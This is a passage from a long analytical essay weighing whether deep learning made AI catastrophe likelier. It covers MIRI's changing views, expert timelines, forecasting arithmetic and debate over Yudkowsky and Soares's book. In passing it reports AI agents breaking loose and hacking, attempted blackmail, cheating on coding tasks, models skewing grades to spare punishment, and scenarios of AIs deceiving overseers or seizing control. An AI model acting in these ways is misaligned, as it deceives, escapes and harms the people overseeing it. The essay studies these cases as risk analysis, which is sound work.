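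How much this should count depends on how likely people were to write a good $U$ by hand. Someone who used to put that chance at 5% might now give people an 80% chance ($s$) of specifying a good goal with a language model's help. If $t$ is 10%, then $s \times t$ is 8%, and deep learning has slightly improved the outlook. For someone who started at 50%, the chance has fallen to 8%. People can therefore agree about today's AI and still disagree about whether deep learning was bad news.

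### Knowing and caring

A commenter on Barnett's essay summarized his argument as saying that human values may be complicated, but a pointer to them is now short, because a program can call GPT and ask it what's good. Barnett accepted this as reasonably accurate. One reply was that a program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered. That instruction is short too, but nobody thinks it solves alignment. Others found the comparison unfair, because a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the situation, while a language model inside the AI could follow every step of the AI's reasoning.

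Yudkowsky objected that you can't simply hook up a function to an AI, because the function has to exist physically, as a person or a button or another AI, and a powerful optimizer could deceive it or take it over. Barnett expects people to avoid this by keeping control of the system that gives the rewards, and he notes that judging a piece of work is usually easier than producing it. Most of the disagreement is therefore about $t$, the chance that training gives the AI the goal people chose.

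Soares also doubts that answering ethical questions well means a model has found what people should ask a superintelligence to pursue. It's easy to know what to do when a woman is in labor and your car has a flat tire. He thinks it's much harder to name something that would still be good if a very powerful AI pursued it as hard as it could, and that ordinary people can't do this directly either. But he thinks careful people could do it *indirectly*, by pointing the AI at a process for working out what humanity wants. If this works, he thinks learning values isn't all that difficult. He sees being able to point an AI at anything at all as most of the problem.

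MIRI is right to distinguish knowing what people value from caring about it. A con artist can understand honesty, and the AI agents that broke loose inside OpenAI could almost certainly have explained why people object to hacking. MIRI's defenders add that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, since an AI that is wrong about chemistry will fail at chemistry. But an AI indifferent to human welfare may still be an excellent chemist.

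But it doesn't follow that any particular model knows what people want without caring about it. Critics answer that developers can penalize cruelty as heavily as they penalize bad chemistry, and ask how anyone can tell that GPT-4 merely predicts what people want. One commenter agreed with MIRI that the problem was never about understanding, but thought that current models *do* care about people's preferences. To this commenter, the open question was whether much more powerful models would keep caring under pressure. That version of the worry seems better because it doesn't depend on showing that today's models are secretly indifferent.

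MIRI's reply weakens the claim that deep learning made catastrophe more likely. If getting an AI to care was always most of the problem, then a hand-built AI would also have had a low value of $t$, and inner alignment replaced an old difficulty instead of adding a new one. Deep learning raised the risk only to the extent that MIRI's researchers would otherwise have worked out how to attach a goal to an agent reliably. They may have had some chance of that, given decades, but the unsolved off-switch problem suggests the chance wasn't large.

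The discussion under Barnett's essay also contains what is probably Yudkowsky's clearest statement that he did update. A comment that appears to be his calls the arrival of AI through deep learning "a huge update against alignment success," because deep learning is "incredibly opaque." It calls the possible central role of language models a small update in favor, since English sentences might become an essential part of how an AI thinks. The comment doesn't cite the missing utility function as a reason for the huge update, but the two complaints are closely connected. If somebody could read the AI's goal, it would matter much less that nobody wrote it. *IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence*, an essay criticizing Yudkowsky and Soares's book, is more hopeful about training AIs to be corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct them or shut them down. But its diagnosis is similar,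 since it argues that the largest remaining obstacle is finding a way to observe how corrigible an AI is.

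## The third reason for alarm: progress came sooner and faster

In January 2016 DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten the European Go champion by five games to none. Yudkowsky wrote that this was a sign that little time remained, unlike Deep Blue's win at chess or self-driving cars. AlphaGo was at least ten years ahead of the trend in computer Go, and people master Go largely by intuition. He concluded that human intelligence was probably less complicated than it looked, and that existing methods had begun to touch on the important parts of it, though he didn't conclude that deep learning in particular would lead to advanced AI.

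A timeline is a person's estimate of when AI will reach some level of ability, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can. In 2010, Yudkowsky and his colleagues had little confidence that AI would reach AGI within a few decades. Pessimists documented their changing timelines better than their changing views on opacity or written goals, because MIRI kept publishing dated accounts of what it expected.

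### MIRI's changing expectations

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, stressed that DeepMind had needed only five months to go from beating the European champion to beating one of the best players in the world. He thought something similar might happen later with more general AI: an exciting result, then a large investment of effort and computing power, then a much bigger result a few months later. He posted this while AlphaGo was winning the third game. After it lost the fourth with some strange moves, he added a note telling readers to treat the essay with caution, since the period in which machines are partly superhuman but still beatable might be longer than he had thought.

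In MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), senior staff wrote that they now considered short timelines more likely. They pointed to AlphaGo, to the money and talent flowing into the field, and to the leading companies' open interest in general intelligence. AlphaGo mattered to them because existing methods had run into surprisingly few obstacles when DeepMind scaled them up, not because they thought it was a big conceptual advance. This suggested that matching people at other things might also take fewer breakthroughs than expected. But the change in their views was moderate. The researchers disagreed with one another, and on average they still gave a medium-to-high probability to AGI not arriving by 2035.

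AlphaGo Zero followed in October 2017. It learned only from games against itself and was superhuman after three days. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky admitted that he would have lost money betting against the speed of its gains. He had mostly argued that AI would advance abruptly once it could improve itself, but AlphaGo Zero advanced abruptly without self-improvement.

In the same month he published an essay arguing that nobody can tell from a breakthrough how many more are needed. People would be in "pretty much the same epistemic state as before" after the next breakthrough, according to MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017). This seems to conflict with calling AlphaGo a sign that time was short. Both can be true if AlphaGo made an early date somewhat likelier without revealing the date, but then it justified only a modest update, like the one MIRI's staff reported.

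MIRI became more worried about time over the next few years. Its *2018 Update* called haste "essential" and said many of the staff were somewhat alarmed by the speed of machine learning. They were looking for a replacement for gradient descent, designed from the start to be transparent, and thought it "very possible" that they could clear up enough confusion before anyone built AGI. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that this project had largely failed. He wasn't sure whether to blame the execution, the theory or the difficulty of the subject. He and Yudkowsky had lost hope partly because the work was going too slowly, given how near AGI might be.

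By January 2024, MIRI (2024) considered it very unlikely that alignment research would advance fast enough to prevent human extinction. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been more impressive than some of the staff expected. They took this as a "further pessimistic update," because it now seemed more plausible that people could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no new ideas. In a fall 2023 poll of most MIRI researchers, the median estimate was nine years until AGI, though one outlier said 52. At the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) called an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments suspended the research.

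MIRI's written position therefore moved from "very possible" to "very unlikely" in a little over five years. The speed of AI progress was only one cause. The failure of the 2017 project would have been evidence that alignment is hard even if AI had been advancing slowly. The 2018 document was also meant to recruit engineers, which may have encouraged MIRI to sound hopeful.

### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

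Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are much harder to suspect of confirmation bias than MIRI's staff, who had been warning about AI for years by then. Both men had spent their careers making neural networks work and had no earlier prediction of doom to defend. If anything, they had a motive not to predict doom, since it would reflect badly on their life's work.

Hinton said in a 2023 interview, quoted in DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field*, that he used to think AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away." He then cut this estimate to 5 to 20 years. In a later lecture, according to Analytics India Magazine, he gave even odds that it would happen within 20 years.

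Hinton changed his mind about more than dates. Fortune (2023) reports that he told MIT Technology Review he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. Brown gives his reasons in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. Hinton had long assumed that computer models were less powerful than the brain. He came to think that digital minds have a large advantage, because many copies of a model can run on different machines and share whatever any one of them learns. A person who knows quantum mechanics can pass it on only through long and painful teaching. If Hinton is right, this advantage would be a reason to worry even if AI arrived slowly.

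Bengio describes his change of mind more fully in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which argues that people could lose control of superhuman AI. He understood the argument, but it didn't much affect him because he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. When ChatGPT came out, he looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed than he had expected. GPT-4 then reasoned even better, although he thought its makers had probably changed little except the amount of computing power, training and data. He revised his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

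Bengio already understood the argument, but the speed of progress convinced him that he had to act on it. He adds that he had avoided thinking about the danger because it's painful to think that one's work might be destructive. His change therefore came partly from a shift in attention rather than from new evidence about the danger.

The two men's later statements complicate the story. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that he now expected the danger within ten years or less, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese news report. He thought 10% was a not unreasonable estimate of the chance of extinction. 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), published on the same site a month later, gives his current figure as 10% to 20% and reports that he first put the risk of catastrophe at about 10% in 2023. Hinton's timeline has shrunk by a factor of three or more, but his risk estimate has hardly moved.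 Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had complained that the number had no basis in science. Hinton replied that he wasn't making a prediction. He wanted to convey that something very serious could really happen, and pointed out that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over. Because he chose the number for that purpose, its stability is weak evidence that his view of the risk has stayed the same.

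In January 2026, Bengio said his optimism had risen "by a big margin" in a year, even though he described the progress of AI agents as exponential (Goldman, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*). He had become more hopeful because of his own research at LawZero, a nonprofit, on an AI that would make honest predictions about the world and have no goals of its own. He thought his team could get it working in a reasonable number of years, perhaps before other companies' systems became too powerful.

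### How a shorter timeline raises the risk

Faster progress makes powerful AI more likely to arrive within a given period. Suppose someone thinks it has a 30% chance of arriving by 2050, and a 50% chance of killing everyone if it does. Her estimate of the risk by 2050 is then 15%. If she raises the chance of arrival to 80%, the risk rises to 40%, though she has learned nothing new about alignment.

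Faster progress affects only forecasts with a deadline, such as Soares's remark about a child born today. Someone who always expected AI to arrive eventually has no reason to think catastrophe likelier in the long run just because AI is coming sooner. One critic of Yudkowsky and Soares made this point in an online argument about their book. His opponent had said that most people are worried because AGI seems to be arriving so quickly, and that they learned this by extrapolating test scores, without a special theory of deep learning. The critic's point holds for the chance that catastrophe ever happens, and his opponent's for the chance that it happens soon.

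To raise the long-run risk, speed has to make alignment less likely to succeed. The obvious way is by leaving less time for it. As an illustration, suppose the time $T$ that researchers need to solve alignment is exponentially distributed with a mean of 30 years. This means that if the problem is still open at the start of a year, they always have the same chance, about 3%, of solving it during that year. The chance that it is unsolved after $t$ years is

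$$P(T > t) = e^{-t/30}.$$

If AGI arrives in 40 years, the chance that people aren't ready is $e^{-40/30}$, or about 26%. If it arrives in 10 years, the chance nearly triples to $e^{-10/30}$, or about 72%.

Of course, nobody forty years ahead of AGI would have known the date. Suppose its arrival is also exponentially distributed, with a mean of $m$ years and no connection to $T$. The chance that AGI comes before a solution is then

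$$\frac{30}{30+m},$$

which is about 43% when $m$ is 40 and 75% when $m$ is 10. The update is smaller, because someone who was unsure of the date should already have worried that AGI would come early.

The effect of losing time also depends on how hard alignment is. If solving it would take three years on average, the chance of failing in ten is only about 4%. If it would take a thousand years on average, the chance of failing is 96% with forty years to work and 99% with ten. Someone who thinks alignment is that hard was already close to certain of failure, though their estimated chance of a good outcome still falls by about three quarters. Losing time therefore raises the estimated chance of failure most for people who think alignment is hard but manageable.

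Yudkowsky and Soares don't seem to be among them. According to a footnote in MIRI's 2024 update, both think that humanity shouldn't attempt alignment at its present level of intelligence. They would prefer that people first find ways to make humans smarter, then leave the problem to those smarter humans. On this view, extra decades would be valuable mainly for work other than today's alignment research.

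The formula's biggest weakness is that it holds the 3% constant. Researchers may learn much more per year once they have real systems to study. One reason to think so comes from Bengio, who says that when he imagined human-level AI as distant, he also imagined it as quite different from existing methods, which made it hard to design safety mechanisms for it. In the extreme case, where only the last ten years before AGI are useful, the chance of failure is 72% whether AGI arrives in 10 years or in 40, so the early arrival of deep learning would not have made failure more likely.

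Fast progress also attracts people and money to alignment. If they raised the annual rate of success fourfold, ten years would give the same chance of success as forty at the old rate. MIRI would reply that more work doesn't help if it's the wrong work, and its 2024 update describes most of the field as working on topics that bypass the core difficulties or assume them away. That may be true, but before large language models MIRI spent three years trying to replace gradient descent and then gave up, which gives little reason to expect that a longer wait would have achieved much.

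The formula also leaves out governments, and slower progress might not have alarmed anyone in time. MIRI's staff thought ChatGPT had made the public and politicians much more willing to discuss extinction. This made the situation look "a little less bleak" to them than it had a year before, even as they lost hope in a technical solution.

### Did surveyed researchers become more worried?

AI Impacts has surveyed large numbers of published AI researchers about when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it might be. In 2022, the combined forecast of 738 researchers gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by about 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports that when AI Impacts repeated the question in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, the combined forecast of 2,778 researchers was 2047, thirteen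 years earlier than the previous year's.

In both years, the median estimate was a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The questions behind this figure had no deadline, so an earlier arrival date should have raised the answer only if the researchers thought that having less time to prepare would make AI more dangerous, and the unchanged median is no evidence that they did.

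We can't conclude much from this, because different people answered in the two years, and a median can stay at a round number like 5% while many individual answers move. The survey also asked some researchers about extinction caused specifically by people's inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10% in both years. This narrower event can't be more probable than the broader one that includes it, so the wording of the question evidently mattered more than a year of startling progress. Forecast dates depend on wording too. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, rather than every task, the answer was 2116.

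### Steep but smooth

AI might arrive early and still advance gradually. Yudkowsky had argued that progress would be more sudden in an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, which MIRI published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself so fast that one small project overtakes the rest of the world. Hanson expected progress to be spread over many companies and to depend on knowledge people had built up over a long time.

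Deep learning looks more like Hanson's picture in one respect. Much of its progress comes from computing power, which companies have to buy and install, so a large jump takes a large, visible investment. After AlphaGo's victory, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* suggested that AI research had turned out "more incremental and predictable" than expected, and that a runaway program in somebody's garage probably wasn't the main danger. If so, people have a better chance to practice on weak systems and to notice trouble before it is fatal.

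Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson from the same games. In his view, one company with one big insight had jumped ahead of everyone else, and its next version did better after DeepMind discarded centuries of human Go knowledge. Hanson answered that AI had often made rapid progress on narrow tasks, and that his question was whether a single system could outpace the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Large language models have since acquired a very broad range of skills quickly, which favors Yudkowsky. But they learned those skills from an enormous amount of human writing, and several companies have stayed fairly close to one another, which is nearer to Hanson's view.

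Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who also expected fairly smooth progress, argued the point with Yudkowsky in late 2021. One of their examples was EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from about two hours of play. Yudkowsky thought it might refute Christiano's view outright if it really needed several times less experience than earlier programs. Christiano was not persuaded, since by his rough estimate methods in this small field had improved fourfold one year, twofold the next and perhaps fourfold again. He expected big surprises to become rarer as more people and money entered a field, and he expected the work leading to transformative AI to be far more crowded than language modeling was in 2021. Yudkowsky thought the decisive advance could just as well come from an area nobody had worked on very hard. Investment in language models then grew enormously, as Christiano's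 view implied, though this doesn't rule out a surprise from elsewhere.

The two men did agree on a test. Christiano recorded in 2022 that he gave less than an 8% chance to an AI performing at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that level, solving five of the six problems. Yudkowsky won, but both had considered a gold medal unlikely, and he had thought it only about twice as likely as Christiano had. Someone who had trusted them equally should therefore now trust Yudkowsky's forecasts at odds of about 2 to 1. The bet also tested how *soon* AI would get good at mathematics, so gradual improvement that was faster than Christiano expected would have produced the same result as a jump.

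Measurements since then show smooth and very fast improvement. The evaluation group METR measures an AI's "time horizon," which is how long a task would take a skilled human if the AI can complete it half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that horizons on its mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. They were around an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

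A gradualist can fairly call that a trend and not an explosion, but the pessimists' third reason depends only on how soon advanced AI arrives. Smooth progress can still leave alignment researchers ten years instead of forty, and Yudkowsky's argument that some mistakes can't be corrected still applies if AI becomes very capable gradually. Pessimists also answer that the explosion may not have started yet. In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that deep learning had scaled and generalized earlier and faster than in the picture he had defended against Hanson. He still confidently predicted runaway self-improvement only for AI well above the level of the most brilliant humans, and was less sure about anything below it.

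According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), Google DeepMind reported on whether self-improvement was already under way and found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment. At the end of November, however, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the latest gains.

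The two accounts may be compatible. AI could be contributing a great deal to each new model while further improvements get harder to find, so that the overall rate of progress stays about the same. For now the October figures deserve more weight because they come from measuring that rate directly. They are evidence against a runaway process having begun, but they are little help in predicting what would happen if people were needed for 10% of the changes instead of 88%.

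Christiano has since become more pessimistic. In September 2026, he said he saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

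## The charge that any evidence is read as confirming doom

In the 2000s Yudkowsky pictured a dangerous AI as a program designed by hand. The book he published with Soares in 2025 is about trained neural networks, and it reaches the same conclusion. In Asterisk, Clara Collier blamed the book's biggest weakness on Yudkowsky and Soares, whom she called "persistently unable to update their priors." She counts herself among the people who seriously worry about superintelligent AI.

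### What the critics say

The book's second chapter argues that people who grow an AI can't put morals into it by hand, so they should expect it to have strange values they can't control or predict. Collier points out that in 2006 Yudkowsky also expected strange values, even though he assumed then that people *would* put everything in by hand. His reason was that an AI's values would change suddenly and drastically as it improved itself. If that's right, she argues, it hardly matters how people build the weaker systems that come first, so it's odd to spend a chapter on it.

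A conclusion can have more than one argument behind it, so it may still be right after one of them fails. But readers might get suspicious if its defenders found a new argument every time somebody answered the last one. Collier has a similar suspicion about the book, whose thesis she calls "selectively permeable to evidence" because the book uses facts about current AI where these help and falls back on pure reasoning where they don't. For example, it mentions Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot persona that flew into a jealous rage at Kevin Roose, but not that companies have since made such outbursts very rare. It also answers five reasons why an AI might let people live, such as to trade with them or keep them as pets, in an exchange that could have taken place in 2008.

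The book's thesis, as *IABIED Book Review* quotes it, is about superintelligence that somebody builds with "anything remotely like current techniques," so it formally differs from the 2006 conclusion. That counts against her, but Yudkowsky was already alarmed in 2006, before anyone had those techniques.

Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, reviewed the book on X. He wrote that he had hoped for a worldview with "meaningful updates" in light of recent AI research but didn't get one. He particularly disliked the comparison with evolution. Developers are trying to produce AIs that will behave a certain way in new surroundings, whereas evolution had no such aim. They can watch an AI in many situations, including ones chosen to trip it up, and can look inside it to a limited extent. They can also train away a general desire for power, which evolution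 strongly rewarded.

The harshest critics are Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They run Mechanize, an AI company, so they have a commercial interest in the answer, and they begin by noting that their critics say their work will destroy the world. Barnett also argued with MIRI about whether language models had made human values easier to specify. The three complain that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee language models, or predict that AI this capable would be easy to make friendly, yet have always said afterward that the new evidence was compatible with their theory. They say the theory explains data only after the fact, whether Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpret their old claims or the claims were vague enough to fit anything.

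These critics think deep learning should have *lowered* the pessimists' estimates of the risk. Language models learn from human writing, so they pick up human values and ways of thinking that nobody knew how to write down for a hand-built agent. Their misbehavior often has familiar causes. Collier notes that chatbots flatter people because flattery keeps them using the product, which is profitable. Developers can also correct each version before they build the next. According to Barnett and colleagues, models became dramatically easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5, although OpenAI never found a general solution to alignment and instead patched the problems it saw after releasing models. Both developments should have encouraged anyone who had expected programmers to get only one chance to type in the right values.

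### Three charges

When critics say that pessimists read everything as confirming doom, they may mean that pessimists never change their conclusion, that they only ever become more pessimistic, or that their theory makes no predictions that could fail. Each of these accusations needs different evidence to support it.

To show that someone's conclusion never changes, a critic needs that person's estimates from before and after important news. Collier has Yudkowsky's verdicts from 2006 and 2025 but no comparable probabilities. MIRI as an organization has clearly changed its view, since it was much more hopeful about alignment research in 2018 than in 2024.

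To show that a pessimist's estimate of the risk only ever rises, a critic needs to know how the pessimist counted many pieces of news. An honest forecaster's estimate would also rise after a run of bad news, so the critic has to find plainly good news that the pessimist ignored or counted as bad. A single exception refutes the strict version of the charge, that pessimists read any evidence as confirming doom. Yudkowsky apparently counted the central role of language models as slightly good news, and MIRI's staff took some comfort in ChatGPT's effect on politicians. A critic could reasonably reply that these exceptions are small.

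A critic who finds MIRI's pessimism suspicious has to decide whether MIRI's mistake is never changing its conclusion or growing more pessimistic, because it can't be doing both.

The complaint that the theory makes no predictions also doesn't combine well with the others, because proving it would excuse the pessimists for never changing their minds. If the theory implies nothing about AI before superintelligence, its supporters are right not to change their minds when ChatGPT turns out to be polite, though they are wrong to become more worried when Sydney doesn't.

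### New arguments for the same conclusion

In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered that the book does take recent developments into account, and that the situation looks "a lot more dire now than it did in 2010." He quoted a private comment by Yudkowsky to explain how the argument had changed. The old worry was that designers would almost succeed, and build an AI that cared about love, happiness and fun but not about music or freedom. Yudkowsky now thinks current technology isn't good enough to get that close. Training might give an AI some values that look roughly right in familiar situations, but once the AI has more options, the outcomes that best satisfy those values would be far from anything its makers hoped for.

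Another reviewer, jdp, says in *jdp reviews IABIED* that the word "paperclip" doesn't appear in the book. Yudkowsky used to insist that an AI would by default want something like a meaningless squiggle. Now he and Soares say that it would have favorite things to fill the world with, and that these probably wouldn't include human beings as they are today. jdp considers this a major improvement.

The reasoning did change, so Collier is wrong if she means that the authors learned nothing. But Bensinger's example won't reassure anyone who suspects that the conclusion only gets more pessimistic, because Yudkowsky replaced one worry with a worse one.

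Collier argues that the book's near-certainty depends on a sudden leap from subhuman to superhuman AI, and that progress has instead been fairly predictable. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't need a leap. She also thought a leap played a major role in the book's disaster story, but Bensinger points out that AI in the story stalls at around the human level, partly to show that a leap isn't essential. He compares gradual progress to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one. Still, the exchange may remind Collier of the surveyor, because a leap was central to the original argument and the conclusion has stayed the same without it.

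Pessimists could answer this suspicion by naming in advance some findings that would make them much less worried. Paul Christiano named in advance a result that might make him more worried. Bensinger recalls that in 2018 Christiano put the chance of an abrupt takeoff at 30%, and that in 2022 he said he might raise it to 50% if he lost his bet with Yudkowsky about AI and mathematics. He later lost the bet.

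Critics of the book can also report evidence against their own objections. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* had objected that Yudkowsky and Soares never show that a capable AI must come to want things. When the reviewer reposted it, he added that an experiment by Anthropic suggested this might be starting to happen. Researchers asked models to grade transcripts and told them that a bad grade would get the transcript's writer punished. The models gave good grades about 74% of the time, but only 3% of the time when told that *good* grades would lead to punishment. Collier could still claim the result as evidence that AIs pick up human values, because if the models wanted anything, it was to spare somebody a punishment.

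### Did the technology ever matter?

Duncan Sabien rejected the premise of Collier's complaint. He wrote that the choice between neural networks and older, logic-based AI was "never a crux" for Yudkowsky, who had made some guesses about it and got some of them wrong. In Sabien's view, the argument had always rested on how powerful a system is and how precisely people can set its goals. He compared Yudkowsky's position to predicting a game against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, where it's easy to say who will win even though nobody can say what the board will look like halfway through.

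This explains well why pessimists kept their conclusion after the technology changed. It also limits how much deep learning can have added to their alarm, because if the kind of technology is mostly irrelevant to the outcome, changing it can't have made an enormous difference.

Barnett had objected to the chess comparison in an earlier online exchange about MIRI. In chess, two players want opposite things, and everyone agrees on what winning means. With AI, he said, it isn't clear that all the humans would be on one side and all the AIs on the other, that the AIs would want to win, or that winning would involve killing everyone.

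Others in that discussion gave better examples of endings that are easier to predict than the events leading up to them. An atom with a half-life of one minute could decay at any moment, but the chance that it lasts an hour is

$$2^{-60},$$

which is less than one in a billion billion. Physicists can be that confident because they have measured how a great many atoms decay, while nobody has seen a superintelligence. People who can predict an ending can usually predict something on the way there, too. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth should be able to say where in the sky it will be next week.

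Sabien thinks MIRI's theory has made predictions of this sort and that they are coming true. He mentions deception, hacking and AIs that develop drives nobody intended. These are successes for MIRI, but some of them didn't require its theory. In 1998, researchers trained a simulated cyclist by rewarding it for riding toward a goal, without penalizing it for riding away, so it rode in circles. Anybody who knew of that experiment could have predicted that later AIs would exploit badly designed rewards, without also predicting that they would kill everyone.

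### Are today's models good news?

The book's online supplement lists six kinds of incident as evidence that AIs have "alien drives." They include attempted blackmail, cheating on programming tasks, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler." Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this behavior is recognizably human, and point out that Hitler was a human being. They add that such incidents are rare, and that most chatbots, like most people, aren't wildly antisemitic.

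S.K., a LessWrong user who answered the Mechanize essay almost paragraph by paragraph, gave stranger cases. One version of ChatGPT developed a persona obsessed with spirals and told users to post messages about it on Reddit. Grok took on the role of MechaHitler after its makers told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Almost no ordinary person would react to that instruction in this way.

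Incidents that both sides can claim aren't much of a test. For them to be a better one, someone would have to say beforehand what an AI with human drives would never do. Another LessWrong commenter was fairly sure that Yudkowsky and Soares would think the same if none of the six incidents had happened. If so, the list illustrates their theory but doesn't support it.

The dispute may also matter less than it seems, because human drives could be dangerous in something far more powerful than everyone else. S.K. says that aligning an AI with human drives might be no easier than stopping Germans from supporting the Nazis. Barnett and his co-authors have a reasonable answer. Yudkowsky and Soares want to make people more intelligent, and if superintelligent humans would be acceptable, AIs that resembled them morally should be too. S.K. replies that one brilliant human couldn't wipe out everyone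 else and then rebuild civilization alone.

Barnett and his Mechanize co-founders also argue that millions of people use AI every day in situations that never came up in training, yet rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares consider friendly behavior weak evidence, since companies train chatbots to sound friendly. Barnett and his co-founders compare this to suspecting a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. A plan to poison everybody could explain the cookies, but so could many other motives, and they think it would be silly to believe in the plot without specific evidence.

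They're right about cookies, but people have a lot of experience with coworkers, including some who could have got away with poisoning them, and none with AIs that could get away with taking over. S.K. points out that no known AI could survive without people, so a model that turned on them would gain nothing. Both sides should therefore expect today's AIs not to try to take over.

The argument that developers can correct each version is harder to dismiss. Barnett and colleagues note that a wide range lies between a powerless agent and one that could conquer the world. Microsoft, for example, is somewhere in the middle, since nobody can simply switch it off but it can't wipe out humanity. AIs will have to pass through that range, and people can study their mistakes along the way. S.K. answers with *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which a company improves its AI version by version but doesn't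 notice when one goes wrong, because nobody can read that version's reasoning. The story shows how correction might fail, but it doesn't show that failure is likely.

Bensinger imagines a ruler who thinks a general can never stage a coup because the general gets only one new soldier a day. Slow growth doesn't make it safer to judge the general by his behavior while he's weak, since he may be waiting until he has enough soldiers.

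But the general may not be that patient. If he disobeys small orders or robs a bank while he has only fifty soldiers, he gives the ruler plenty of warning. The agents that broke loose inside OpenAI behaved more like the impatient general, and people found out. This gives the critics some support, because it suggests that people will notice trouble before it's fatal. Bensinger would say that companies waste such warnings. He thinks they patch the behavior they can see without finding its cause, so a patch can fail when a user switches to Portuguese. Much depends on whether patching teaches an AI to behave well or to wait until it's powerful enough to misbehave successfully.

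MacAskill expects each generation of AI to help people align the next one. Bensinger says MIRI regards present-day research as "insufficient, not irrelevant." In a reply to Bensinger's post, MacAskill asked how anyone could be so sure that it's insufficient, even with help from advanced AI and any extra time people manage to gain. He estimated the risk at 1% to 10%, and thought that anything from 1% to 40% would justify trying many measures at once. The replies he had seen didn't persuade him that takeover was overwhelmingly likely, or that only a decades-long delay to AI would help.

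### When two theories agree until the end

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks the word "unfalsifiable" misleads people in this debate. He argues that it describes a relation between two theories. If one theory says superintelligence will kill everyone and another says it won't, and both predict the same events until then, nothing that happens in the meantime can favor either one, so the optimistic theory is as untestable as the pessimistic one.

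This follows from the usual rule for weighing evidence. Let $D$ be the theory that superintelligence will be fatal, $S$ the theory that it will be safe, and $E$ everything people observe before it arrives. Then

$$\frac{P(D \mid E)}{P(S \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid D)}{P(E \mid S)} \times \frac{P(D)}{P(S)}.$$

If both theories make $E$ equally probable, the first fraction on the right is 1 and the odds don't change, so a critic can't treat the lack of evidence for $D$ as a reason to believe $S$. People would have to choose between the theories on other grounds, such as the quality of the arguments or, as Barnett prefers, the good safety record of earlier technologies.

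Kokotajlo adds that pessimists did make predictions that could have failed, but in arguments with different opponents. They said that powerful AI was coming when most people thought it was impossible or very far off. Many of those people now accept that it's coming, and say that the rest of the theory is untestable. He has a point, but being right about the arrival of AI is little evidence of being right about its consequences. Other futurists, such as Ray Kurzweil, also predicted powerful AI and were much more optimistic about it.

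One commenter objected that falsifiability in the ordinary sense isn't symmetric. A theory which says that the sky is green is easy to refute, but a theory which says that the sky may or may not be green is compatible with any sky at all. The objection matters because a vague theory loses ground whenever a more definite one turns out to be right. Suppose optimists had given a 90% chance to each new GPT model being easier to control than the last, while pessimists had said 50%. From GPT-1 to GPT-5 there were four such steps. If all four went the optimists' way, and each counts as a separate test, the odds shift toward the optimists by a factor of

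$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.5}\right)^4 \approx 10.$$

If the pessimists would also have said 90%, because companies can't sell products that ignore their customers, the odds don't shift. The symmetry reply therefore defends pessimists only if they expected what happened, which they would have to show from what they wrote at the time.

Kokotajlo would rather apply the test to people than to theories, by asking who makes specific forecasts and offers to bet on them. He thinks MIRI does better at this than most intellectuals, though worse than some others who write about AI risk. His own case suggests that pessimists can be specific. He thinks an outcome about as bad as human extinction is more likely than not, and he has published detailed predictions for the next several years. Barnett, who disagrees with him about a great deal, says he wouldn't normally call Kokotajlo's views "unfalsifiable".

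## The view that readable AI was never available

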